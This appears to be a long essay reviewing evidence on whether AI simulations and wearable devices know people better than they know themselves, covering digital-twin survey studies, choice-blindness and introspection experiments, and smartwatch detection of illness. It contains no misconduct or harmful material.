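To simulate a participant, the researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 material about that person and told it to answer the survey questions exactly as they would. The material was either five demographic facts (age, gender, race, ideology and party), a paragraph the participant had written about themselves, their interview transcript, their answers to other survey questions, or both the transcript and the answers.

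Park and colleagues left the question they were predicting out of the survey answers in the prompt, so that a simulation couldn't look up the answer. When predicting a personality trait, they left out every question about that trait. They also compared all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and stopped scoring 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated an interview question, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. With those 27 included, the interview simulations would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%. Some of the other 150 questions are still closely related to one another. For example, the prompt for predicting someone's view of sex before marriage could include her view of sex between young teenagers. This overlap probably helps the simulations that use survey answers.

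### Half of the gap, or two-thirds

An answer on the General Social Survey counted as correct only if it exactly matched the participant's first answer. The table adds two scores to Park and colleagues' accuracy figures. The first is accuracy as a share of the retest figure. The second is the corrected score, which uses the most common answer as the floor and the retest as the ceiling.

| Forecast | Accuracy | Share of retest | Corrected score |
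|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

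The demographic simulations reach 76% of the retest figure but close only about 5% of the gap between guessing the most common answer and the retest. Simulations built from interview and survey answers together close about 67% of it. Unlike the twins in Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, these simulations clearly used information about the individual. The exact scores are less certain, partly because the floor uses the participants' own most common answers, which nobody knew in advance. The most common answers in the public 2022 survey were right only 56.3% of the time on the 132 questions they covered. A perfect forecaster would also beat the retest, so the true ceiling is probably higher and the corrected scores lower.

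The well-known 85% figure came from the researchers' earlier analysis, which used GPT-4o. They also scored GPT-4o simulations on the 150 remaining questions. The simulations based on interviews got 65.6% right, which the researchers calculated as 83% of the retest score. But they closed only 31% of the gap between the baseline of always giving the most common answer and the retest score. The simulations based on demographic facts got 56.2%, which is worse than that baseline.

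Claude Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o, whether the simulations were built from interviews or from demographic facts. The interviews added 9.4 points over demographic facts with GPT-4o and 9.0 with Claude Opus 5.5. By this measure, two years of progress made models better at predicting how people answer in general, but no better at learning from one person's account of her life.

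Training on other people's answers helped more. An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, improved from 69.0% to 75.2% accuracy after training on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the questions it would have to predict. When trained with demographic facts alone, it reached only 62.2%, so the gain depended on having detailed material about each person. But decision trees, an ordinary machine-learning method, reached 72.6% when trained on demographics and the other survey answers, without the interviews. That is practically the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with both sources, although the trees had the advantage of training on other participants' answers to each question.

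### What the model took from the interview

A model can get a survey answer from an interview in two obvious ways. In retrieval, it finds an answer the participant already gave, perhaps while talking about something else. In inference, it works out the answer from other things she said. For example, someone who mentions that she has been on disability benefits for 17 years almost certainly has no supervisor at work.

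Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and label every scored question to estimate how often the transcripts stated or implied the answer. The transcript stated the answer to 10.5% of a person's questions and implied it for another 31%. The combined share was highest for facts and self-descriptions, at about 70%, compared with about a quarter for political, social and moral attitudes. The same model produced the simulations and the labels, so an answer counts as implied if that model labels it implied.

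Some of the inferences were much looser than the one about the supervisor. The model used a participant's remark that she was very liberal on almost everything to infer her view of the death penalty. Guessing that a liberal opposes the death penalty is reasonable, but it will be wrong for those who support it.

On questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, the interview simulations still did about five points better than the demographic ones. Park and colleagues say they can't fully explain why. A person's manner of speaking might reveal things she doesn't say outright, but the model mostly used the content of the interviews. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries of that content, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. The useful content was also spread over the whole conversation. A random fifth of the transcript, about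 24 minutes of talk, was enough for 67.1%, which is roughly three-quarters of the interview's advantage over always guessing the most common answer.

A model that retrieves what a person told it gives no evidence that it knows her better than she knows herself. Inferring her answers takes more skill, but here the model inferred only answers that she could give herself.

### The stereotyping objection

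Peng and colleagues found that digital twins often give the answers the model predicts for people of that type. Park and colleagues repeated some of these tests. For 200 participants, they compared each simulation with the person and with a generic simulation that had no personal data. Simulations built from demographic data gave the same answer as the generic one 75% of the time and the same answer as the person 61% of the time. Simulations built from interview and survey answers matched the generic one 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

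The next, stricter test measured whether a simulation agreed more often with the person or with the model's prediction from her demographic facts. Simulations based on the self-written paragraph were 15.6 points closer to the demographic prediction. Those based on interview and survey answers were 3.6 points closer to the person, with a 95% range from 1.1 to 6.1.

This partly answers the objection. The combined simulations are not just stereotypes, but a margin of 3.6 points is small. Agreeing with the demographic prediction is not always a fault, because many people hold the views that their age and party suggest. A sharper test would use only the questions on which a person's answer differs from the demographic prediction and count how often the simulation matches that answer.

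Another of the team's measures suggests that the stereotype still influences the simulations somewhat. The average strength of the correlation between an attitude and political ideology was .26 among the participants, .57 among the demographic simulations and .38 among the combined ones. So even with a two-hour interview and a long survey, the simulated people's attitudes followed their ideology more closely than the real people's did. Some of that excess is normal in any forecast, because people's random changes of mind weaken the link between ideology and their actual answers, and a good forecast leaves those changes out.

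The personality results show a similar partial gain. The demographic simulations were off by 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as always predicting the average score for each trait. The combined simulations were off by 0.47, compared with 0.30 for the participants' retest, so they closed about half of the gap. Park and colleagues also report a correlation of .73 for the demographic simulations, but this is a profile correlation, which can be high for a forecaster who knows only the average person.

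### Games with real money

The simulations failed on the games. In one, the participant got $5 and decided how much to give to a stranger. In another, she could send some of $3 to a partner, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. She also played the partner's part. In the remaining two, she chose whether to contribute money to a group or keep it, and whether to cooperate with another player or betray him. The researchers told participants that one randomly chosen game would determine a bonus.

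They put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between forecast and choice, so lower is better:

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Sample mean for each game | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 0.27 |
| Interview | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Participants' own retest | 0.21 |

The differences between the simulations could be due to chance, and Park and colleagues conclude that no prompted simulation beat the sample mean, although the rounded figure for the demographic simulations is 0.01 lower than the mean's. Personal data did not improve the simulations and may have made them worse. Across the five games, the combined simulations' choices correlated .45 with the person's, compared with .56 for the demographic simulations.

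Claude Opus 5.5 searched the 200 interview transcripts and found none that stated how the person would play. It found a basis for guessing in only 5.5% of cases. The simulations instead relied on general assumptions about how people behave with money, and these were wrong in a consistent direction. The simulations' choices were closer than the participants' to the ones that earn the most, a tendency researchers call hyper-rationality.

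Park and colleagues suggest that people describe their values in an interview without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The students who predicted they would buy more daffodils than they did also misjudged how they would act on their values, but they overestimated their own generosity, while the simulations made people out to be more selfish than they were. A model that had simply accepted participants' good opinion of themselves would have made them out to be less selfish than they were.

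The contrast with the attitude questions is real, but personal insight was also hard to show in the games. Models trained on other participants had a lower error, 0.24 or 0.25, and got it by giving nearly everyone the same answer. This is possible because the median of a set of numbers is the single forecast with the smallest average distance from them. With this measure and stakes of a few dollars, even participants' own earlier choices predicted their later ones with an error only 0.03 or 0.04 lower than those models had. To show personal insight, a study would need choices that people repeat more reliably, such as how much they save each month.

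### The missing self-forecast

The researchers didn't ask participants to forecast the answers they would give two weeks later. The study therefore measures how closely a model can imitate a person's answers, but it can't show whether the model predicts them better than the person would. For 200 participants, the researchers also asked the simulations for the probability of each possible answer and calculated Brier scores. If those participants had stated probabilities too, the researchers could have compared the two directly.

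The published figures still allow a rough comparison. Most of the accuracy scores use the first round of answers, which participants gave shortly after the interview. A forecast should face the later answers, and Park and colleagues report that version as a check:

| Simulation based on | Accuracy, first answers | Accuracy, answers two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 70.7% |
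| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 60.3% |

The simulations that used survey answers lost the most accuracy, and the demographic ones lost almost none. A likely reason is that the survey answers in the prompt came from the same sitting as the answers they helped to predict. If someone was in a bad mood that day, it affected both sets of answers, and the model could use one to predict the other. That mood was little help in predicting answers given two weeks later.

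A participant who predicted that she would repeat every answer she had just given would have been right 79.5% of the time, almost nine percentage points more than the best of these simulations. But she would have known her first answers, which the model did not see. Given those answers, the model could have made the same prediction and matched her accuracy. Either could then have done better only by predicting which fifth of her answers would change, and neither the participants nor the model tried to do that.

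### Twins made from existing records

Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the first round alone. Other researchers have tried to build twins from surveys people had already answered for other purposes, which is closer to what a company with years of customer records could do.

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built digital twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has followed households for 41 years. Three open models predicted these people's answers to 183 withheld questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, but this measure gives partial credit for near misses, so it can't be compared with the 72.8% of the American simulations. The best correlation across people was .590, about three times what Peng and colleagues found. This may be because Kinzinger and Hartmann withheld questions from the same panel that supplied the data, where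 many answers are probably related, whereas Peng and colleagues ran new studies on unrelated topics. Predictions were also better when the models received a person's raw answers instead of a written portrait, and the last quarter of the information added little.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, in which twins of Dutch panel members were built from their answers before 2023 and tested on the same people's answers from 2023 on. With no personal data, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the later answers exactly. It matched 50.7% with 34 background facts and 53.1% with a profile of the person and their most relevant earlier answers. Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 53.6%, compared with 51.5% from the background facts alone. With either model, years of earlier answers added only about two points to the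 result from background facts. The study did not repeat the questions after a short interval, so it is unclear how much more the models could have gained.

The twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and on people with common patterns of answers. They did worst on people with rare patterns, for whom knowledge of the individual would matter most. Jia and colleagues conclude that such twins can approximate how a population answers but are limited in predicting how individuals do. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, on which many of the tested models had a low average error because they stayed close to typical scores.

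### Replacing human respondents

Kinzinger and Hartmann note that Simile, a company that sells simulated survey respondents, raised $100 million in February 2026. Three of the 11 people who wrote the American interview study, Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, cofounded Simile, and a fourth, Robb Willer, holds equity in it. A fifth, Jonne Kamphorst, cofounded Prior Foundry, which also sells simulations of populations.

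Park and colleagues disclose these ties. They state that the design, data collection and first analyses came before either company existed, and that the revisions came afterward. The team registered its main measures in advance, but not the simulations based on survey answers, the trained models or the measures of distortion, so the 72.8% and 75.2% come from analyses added later. The paper does report the failure on the games in its abstract, and the code is public. The team withholds the interview transcripts for privacy, so outsiders can't rebuild the interview simulations from scratch.

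Twins can replace respondents only to the extent that they predict the answers of people who weren't surveyed. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, using 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 in which GPT-4.1-mini had played the twins. In an experiment, researchers give two groups different versions of a question and compare their average answers. A twin may predict the difference between those averages well, but to replace a missing person it must also predict whether she would answer above or below her own group's average. The correlation *r* between people's and twins' answers within a group measures this, and twins can reduce the number of human respondents needed by a fraction of at most about *r*².

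The median correlation was .028. In one experiment on how a choice was framed, the twins reproduced the difference between the groups fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 among people), but they barely predicted individuals' responses (a correlation of .003). In the experiment with the highest correlation, .260, the twins got the direction of the effect wrong.

When a study has recruited only 90% of the people it planned for, twins can make up for the missing 10% only if the correlation is above about .32 (*r*² above 0.10). None of the 12 experiments reached that level, and even the best could have reduced the number of respondents needed by at most 7%.

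Wang and colleagues then tested six models on a more favorable case, in which Democrats and Republicans guess how the other party sees them, so a respondent's party is directly relevant. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, .222, and the largest possible saving was 6.9%. Fuller descriptions of the respondents moved some models closer to the human results and others further away.

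## Experiments on whether people know their own reasons

A simulation can reproduce a person's answers without anyone learning why she gave them. But the claim that a model knows her better than she knows herself can also be about her reasons. For example, the accountant may say she wants to leave her job because of her pay, while the chatbot's explanation is her new manager.

The usual argument for believing the chatbot starts from the claim that people can't look inward and see what caused their choices. On this view, someone explaining a choice works out the cause much as an onlooker would, from what she did and from her ideas about why people do such things. An onlooker with fuller records and better ideas should then work it out better, and an AI model could be that onlooker.

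Nisbett and Wilson argued in their classic paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked for their reasons, people name whatever cause seems plausible. They are often right, because plausible causes are often the real ones, but an onlooker with the same ideas about what is plausible would be right about as often. Nisbett and Wilson thought it "frightening" to know the workings of one's own mind no better than "an outsider with intimate knowledge of one's history". A chatbot that stores months of a person's conversations is close to being such an outsider.

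### Four identical pairs of stockings

Their best-known evidence came by accident from a fake consumer survey in shops, where they tried unsuccessfully to influence people's opinions of clothes through smell. In one version, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no.

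Newell and Shanks (2014) interpret the stocking result differently in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, a critical review of evidence that people are unaware of what drives their decisions. Suppose shoppers look at the stockings from left to right and prefer each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before. They will end up with the last pair. They choose by comparing pairs, and position only sets the order of the comparisons. A shopper who denies that position influenced her would then be right about her own reasoning, although she would have missed something about how the display affected it. Newell and Shanks also argue that many famous results in this field depend on poor measures of awareness, for example because researchers asked about something other than what participants had relied on. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics have misidentified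 what introspection should be able to reveal in the stocking case.

Under either interpretation, a researcher could learn something the shopper didn't know, but only by comparing many shoppers, and what she learned was true of shoppers in general. About a quarter of them would have picked the right-hand pair even if position had no effect, and nobody could tell which ones.

### The job applicant who spilled her coffee

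Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows compared people's explanations with those of observers. They gave women a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Each participant rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each of these five factors had affected each rating.

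The researchers calculated each detail's real effect by comparing average ratings from files with and without it. Observers, who saw no file, guessed how each detail would affect such ratings.

| Rating | Correlation of participants' explanations with real effects | Correlation of participants' explanations with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
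| Sympathy for clients | .14 | .84 |
| Likeability | −.31 | .89 |

The observers were about as accurate as the participants on all four ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups used the same common theories, which happen to be correct about intelligence. They proposed counting a person's explanation as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than that of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

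The rule is sensible, but the experiment is weaker than its correlations suggest. Each correlation is calculated from only five pairs of averages, one pair for each detail, so a value such as .14 or −.31 could easily be due to chance. The averages also can't show whether any particular woman was right about herself, since nobody rated the same applicant both with and without the coffee. Critics who reanalysed the data with other statistical tests found clear evidence that participants had some access to their reasons.

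Even if we take the result at face value, the observers were only as accurate as the participants. For their series of small experiments, Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to misjudge what had influenced them, but their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' explanations.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

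Participants noticed 13% of the switches at once. Including those they later said they had noticed, the total was at most 26%. Switches between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice. Most participants explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the explanations of real choices. Some explanations fit only the wrong face, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman said she liked the dark hair. Others fit only the face they had chosen, such as praise for a smile when the face in the photograph was solemn. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a switch. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

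The experiment is strong evidence that a confident explanation may be unrelated to the choice it is supposed to explain. It doesn't show that people's explanations of their real choices are usually wrong, because the participants were explaining a choice that somebody else had swapped.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the method to moral opinions. In a park, 160 people rated how far they agreed with 12 statements on a clipboard. A hidden slip of paper let the researchers reverse the meaning of two statements after they had been rated. The participants then read some of the statements aloud and explained their ratings. They corrected 47% of the reversals, counting those they pointed out afterwards, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. People with stronger opinions noticed more often, but about a third of the reversals went unnoticed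 even when the original rating was at the end of the scale.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, ran an experiment during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. While a participant answered 12 political questions, the experimenter secretly filled in a copy that favoured the opposing side and then stuck it over the original. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted the altered overall score as their own. By the end, 10% had switched their voting intention from one side to the other and 19% had moved from one side to undecided. The researchers' larger figure of 48% willing to consider changing sides also includes people who were undecided from the start.

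The effect on votes may not be general. In Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes a similar trick with 56 people, who noticed 40% of the alterations they had to explain. None of those who had first named a presidential candidate changed their voting intention. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that participants corrected 12% of alterations in one experiment and 41% in another, possibly because the first used a magic trick on paper, while the second used a less magical procedure on a computer, and people know that computers go wrong. Someone who sees answers on a paper form she has just filled in will conclude that they are either her opinions or several large mistakes. She is inferring her opinions from outside evidence, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect, but the inference is reasonable because paper forms don't normally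 change.

Some participants may also notice the switch and not mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran the experiment on a computer with colour photographs and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants reported 56% of the switches at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 83% of the switches they had not reported, and their pupils had also widened during the unreported switches. Ten people never reported a switch, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

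However, when Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, as in the original study, participants later picked out only 29% of the switches they had not reported. A quarter of all switches went unreported both during and after the experiment. Participants' pupils widened on these trials too, but this doesn't prove they were aware of the switch. Choice blindness probably arises partly because some people notice a switch but don't report it, and how much this contributes depends on the pictures and the procedure.

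### How well people report what mattered to them

Finding out how well people know their real reasons requires a way to identify those reasons without asking. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, inferred them from repeated choices. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, that differed in nine features, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. The researchers then estimated how much weight each person had given to each feature. In its simplest form, their model was:

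value of a home = *w*₁ × size + *w*₂ × kitchen quality + *w*₃ × traffic + …

The weights *w* are the ones that best explain the person's choices, assuming she tends to pick the home with the higher value. The researchers also allowed for shortcuts, such as basing the choice on a single feature. After making their choices, participants reported the weights they thought they had used.

In the two studies of homes, the reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at .80 and .86 on average. For films, the average was .57. Many people had chosen homes by a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still .75, .82 and .52. Participants were less accurate about which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% reported them correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance.

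Morris and colleagues then paid observers to study another person's choices and report that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was about .63 for homes and .32 for films, clearly below the participants' own. Participants therefore passed Nisbett and Wilson's test, even though these observers had much more information than a general description. Observers of a similar age, race and background to the person they judged did no better than the others, which suggests that the participants' advantage didn't come only from shared ideas about what such people want.

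The result surprised specialists. When 147 decision scientists predicted the average correlation for homes, their mean guess was .44, and only three guessed as high as .80.

These conditions favoured self-knowledge. The researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, and every feature was labelled on the screen. Position, which affected choices in the stocking experiment, was not among the features. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that people would be especially blind to factors like order and position. Both results could therefore be right, if people mostly know which features they care about but often don't notice how the presentation of the options influences them.

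*Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, found weaker self-knowledge. Parents rated how important seven features were to them, and these ratings had an average correlation of .39 with the weights inferred from their choices. This figure can't be compared directly with those for homes and films, because it is a correlation across people and those are profile correlations. On a more practical measure, parents' stated weights implied a different school from their inferred weights in 16% of the choices.

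People's accuracy in the Morris study also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight didn't predict who would be accurate. An observer could therefore know some people's reasons better than they do, but people's own sense of insight is a poor guide to who those people are.

### Testing the model's explanation

None of these experiments tested a machine's explanation. If the accountant is wrong that she is leaving because of pay, the model could still be wrong that she is leaving because of her manager, since the real reason might be her commute. A language model also learns much of what it can say about motives from people's writing, so its explanations may draw on the same common theories that misled both the participants and the observers in the study of job applicants.

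The accountant's agreement with the model is also poor evidence. People in the choice blindness studies accepted and defended opinions opposite to their own, and someone who hears an adviser's explanation may adopt it in the same way.

Agreement with weights like those in the Morris study can't settle the matter either. The researchers estimated these weights by fitting an equation to a person's choices, so an AI system that fitted the same equation to the same choices would match the weights perfectly. The AI therefore couldn't lose this test, just as the person couldn't lose in the questionnaire studies.

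A better test is to remove the supposed reason and see whether the choice changes. Nisbett and Wilson did a version of this with 152 students, who read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students' copies left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the passage, 86% said it had increased the scene's emotional impact, but those who read the scene without it reported practically the same impact. A model's explanation should be tested the same way, and it supports the claim that the model knows better only if it predicts the effect of the removal better than the person's own explanation does.

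Suppose the accountant chooses one job offer from each of 60 pairs. In each pair, one offer has better pay and the other a better manager, and the offers also differ in hours and commute. She then says that pay matters most to her, while the model's explanation is that the manager does. Both have access to all 60 choices. Two weeks later she chooses again, with 20 pairs unchanged, 20 altered to offer equal pay and 20 altered to have equally good managers. Before this second round, she and the model each forecast how many of her choices will change in each group. The researcher makes a third forecast from the average results of other accountants who have taken the test. The figures are invented.

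| Second round | Her forecast of changed choices | Model's forecast | Average of other accountants | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 20 pairs | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 pairs with equal pay | 10 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 20 pairs with equal managers | 4 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Three of the accountant's choices changed even though the offers were the same, so this is roughly her ordinary inconsistency. Making the pay equal changed hardly more than that, while making the managers equal changed three times as many. She had expected the reverse. Her forecast implies that each choice had an even chance of changing when pay was equal. If that were true, four or fewer changes out of 20 would happen only about six times in a thousand. The model's forecasts were close on both, and they were also more accurate than the average of other accountants, so it had learned something about her in particular.

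In each pair, one offer has the better pay and the other has the better manager, because if one offer had both, she might still choose it after the researcher made either the pay or the managers equal, even if both mattered to her.

The model could forecast well but explain badly, since it might have picked up a pattern in her choices that has little to do with the reason it gives. To test the explanation, the researcher could give her written explanation to one group of strangers and the model's to another, then ask both groups to forecast the changes. If the group that read the model's explanation forecasts better than the group that read hers, the model's explanation contains real information about her reasons.

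The explanation may still be too vague. "The manager" could mean his temper or the messages he sends at ten in the evening. Telling these apart would require another round of offers that keep his temper the same but vary the evening hours.

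## Detecting illness and mood before the person notices

An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, can show whether the accountant's heart beats irregularly, but no instrument can show why she wants to leave her firm. Illness is therefore one of the fairest tests of the claim that a model knows people better than they know themselves, because the model's answer and the person's can both be checked against a medical fact. To show that the model was right and the person was wrong, researchers also need a record of what she believed at the time, and most studies don't have one.

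### Irregular pulses

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. It often comes and goes, and many people who have it feel nothing. Some smartwatches check for it with a light sensor that measures the pulse at the wrist. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) tested the Apple Watch's alerts on 419,297 volunteers who said they didn't have the condition. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 of them (0.52%) received an alert. The researchers mailed ECG patches to people with alerts, and 450 returned usable recordings, of which 34% showed atrial fibrillation.

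The other 66% of alerts may still have been correct, because people put on the patch 13 days after the alert on average, and by then their rhythm might have been normal. When the watch issued another alert while someone was wearing the patch, the ECG confirmed it 84% of the time. But these people had already had one alert, so they were much more likely than other wearers to have the condition, and the 84% doesn't apply to first alerts. The researchers sent patches only to people with alerts, so they couldn't count the cases the watch missed.

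We can't tell much about what the volunteers had noticed from their statement that they didn't have atrial fibrillation. Someone with no diagnosis may still have felt her heart flutter, and some volunteers did have a diagnosis. Of the people who began a video visit with a study doctor after their first alert, 18% reported an earlier diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or a related condition and had to leave the study.

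A newer trial, *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026), comes closer to recording what people noticed. Researchers at two Dutch centres randomly assigned 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke to six months of smartwatch monitoring or usual care. People in the watch group recorded a 30-second ECG whenever they felt symptoms or received an alert, according to NEJM Clinician. The watch group had more new diagnoses, and 57.1% of its episodes came without symptoms, while all those in the usual-care group came with symptoms, according to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*.

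The first percentage is good evidence that a watch can detect episodes people don't feel. The comparison between the groups is less informative, because people under usual care who felt nothing had little reason to ask for an ECG, so their silent episodes probably went undetected. In the watch group, the other 43% of episodes came with symptoms, which were one of the two cues for recording an ECG, so some of that group's advantage may come from people noticing symptoms and having a device at hand to check them.

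### Blood pressure that nobody feels

High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so people are unlikely to notice it. In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared an Apple Watch feature that looks for signs of it in 30 days of pulse data. In its validation study, Apple (2025) had people with no diagnosis of high blood pressure measure their blood pressure at home with an arm cuff, twice a day for 30 days. The watch alerted 41.2% of the 585 people whose cuff readings were high and 7.7% of the 1,278 whose readings were not.

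University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) describes an analysis that applied Apple's error rates to American adults who were unaware of having high blood pressure. The table gives the probability that such a person does have it:

| Group | Before any result | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
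| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

Among 1,000 of the people aged 60 or over, 450 have high blood pressure without knowing it. The watch would alert about 185 of them, along with about 42 people who don't have it. The other 265 people with high blood pressure would get no alert, and the researchers worry that some would feel reassured and skip a proper check.

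Older people who assume that their blood pressure is normal are wrong almost half the time. Knowing the base rate would correct much of that mistake. A woman of 65 who learns that 45% of people like her have high blood pressure has good reason to get checked, even if she doesn't own a watch. The rest of the mistake comes from the watch having information that she lacks, as Angelina Jolie lacked information about her genes before her test. If the woman buys a cuff and uses it properly, she has the same kind of readings that Apple used to score the watch, so the watch can't do better than she does.

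### How many alarms are right

Alerts are right more often for older people mainly because more of them have the condition. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people for an illness that 5% of them have. It detects 70% of the people who are ill (its sensitivity) and gives no alarm to 80% of those who are healthy (its specificity). Then 35 of the 50 ill people get an alarm, but so do 190 of the 950 healthy people. Only 35 of the 225 alarms, about 16%, are right. If *p* is the base rate of the illness, then:

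share of alarms that are right = *p* × sensitivity ÷ (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

The same model gives very different results at other base rates:

| Base rate | True alarms per 1,000 people | False alarms per 1,000 people | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 198 | 3% |
| 5% | 35 | 190 | 16% |
| 20% | 140 | 160 | 47% |
| 45% | 315 | 110 | 74% |

At a base rate of 5%, people who all assume they are well are right 95% of the time, while the model is right about only 795 of the 1,000. Counting correct answers is a poor comparison, though, because the assumption never identifies an ill person. Comparing probabilities is better. If the model assigns a 16% probability of illness after an alarm and 2% otherwise, its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.044. People who are certain they are well score 0.050, and people who know the base rate and say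 5% score 0.0475. The alarm contains information about the individual, but the model's error is only about 7% lower than that of the base rate alone.

Some of the true alarms also go to people who already suspected they were ill. Suppose 30 of the 50 ill people already suspect something is wrong, and the model detects them at the same rate as the other 20. Then 21 of the true alarms go to people who already had a suspicion and 14 to people who didn't. Only 14 of the 225 alarms, about 6%, are both correct and new to the person. This figure matters most for the claim, and calculating it requires asking people what they suspected before the alarm.

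Sensitivity and specificity can also be lower outside the clinic. *Wearables and Atrial Fibrillation*, a review, describes a test of software that looked for atrial fibrillation in Apple Watch data. Among patients undergoing a procedure to restore their heart rhythm, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 90.2%. Among outpatients who reported having the condition, both were about 68%. If 5% of the people monitored had the condition, about 34% of alarms would be correct at the first set of rates and 10% at the second.

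### Infection before symptoms

Research on smartwatches and Covid-19 is useful here because participants reported the date they first noticed symptoms. Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-symptomatic detection of COVID-19 from smartwatch data*, studied 32 infected people from a group of nearly 5,300. In 26 of them, heart rate, daily steps or sleep had changed. Zhu, Watkinson and Clifton (2020), in *Smartwatch data help detect COVID-19*, a commentary on this and a similar study, report that 22 of the 32 would have received an alert on or before the day their symptoms began. None of them received one, because the researchers applied their methods to stored data afterwards. Healthy participants would have received alerts too, some possibly because of the end-of-year holidays.

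*Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data* describes a later test in which the system ran while people wore their watches. It generated alerts for 67 of 84 infected people (80%), and the warning signs appeared a median of three days before symptoms. Stress, alcohol and travel also set off alerts, but on fewer days (1.15 per person, compared with 3.42 for people with Covid-19). The study had 3,318 participants, so if the lower figure applied to everyone without a known infection, infected people would account for only about 7% of all days with an alert.

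These are the best results so far for a device that detects an illness before the person does. However, the date of the first symptom is when a person noticed a change in her body, and she may have suspected she was infected before then. If her husband tested positive on Monday, she may have expected to fall ill before her watch showed anything. A fair test would have included her own daily estimate of how likely she was to have the virus.

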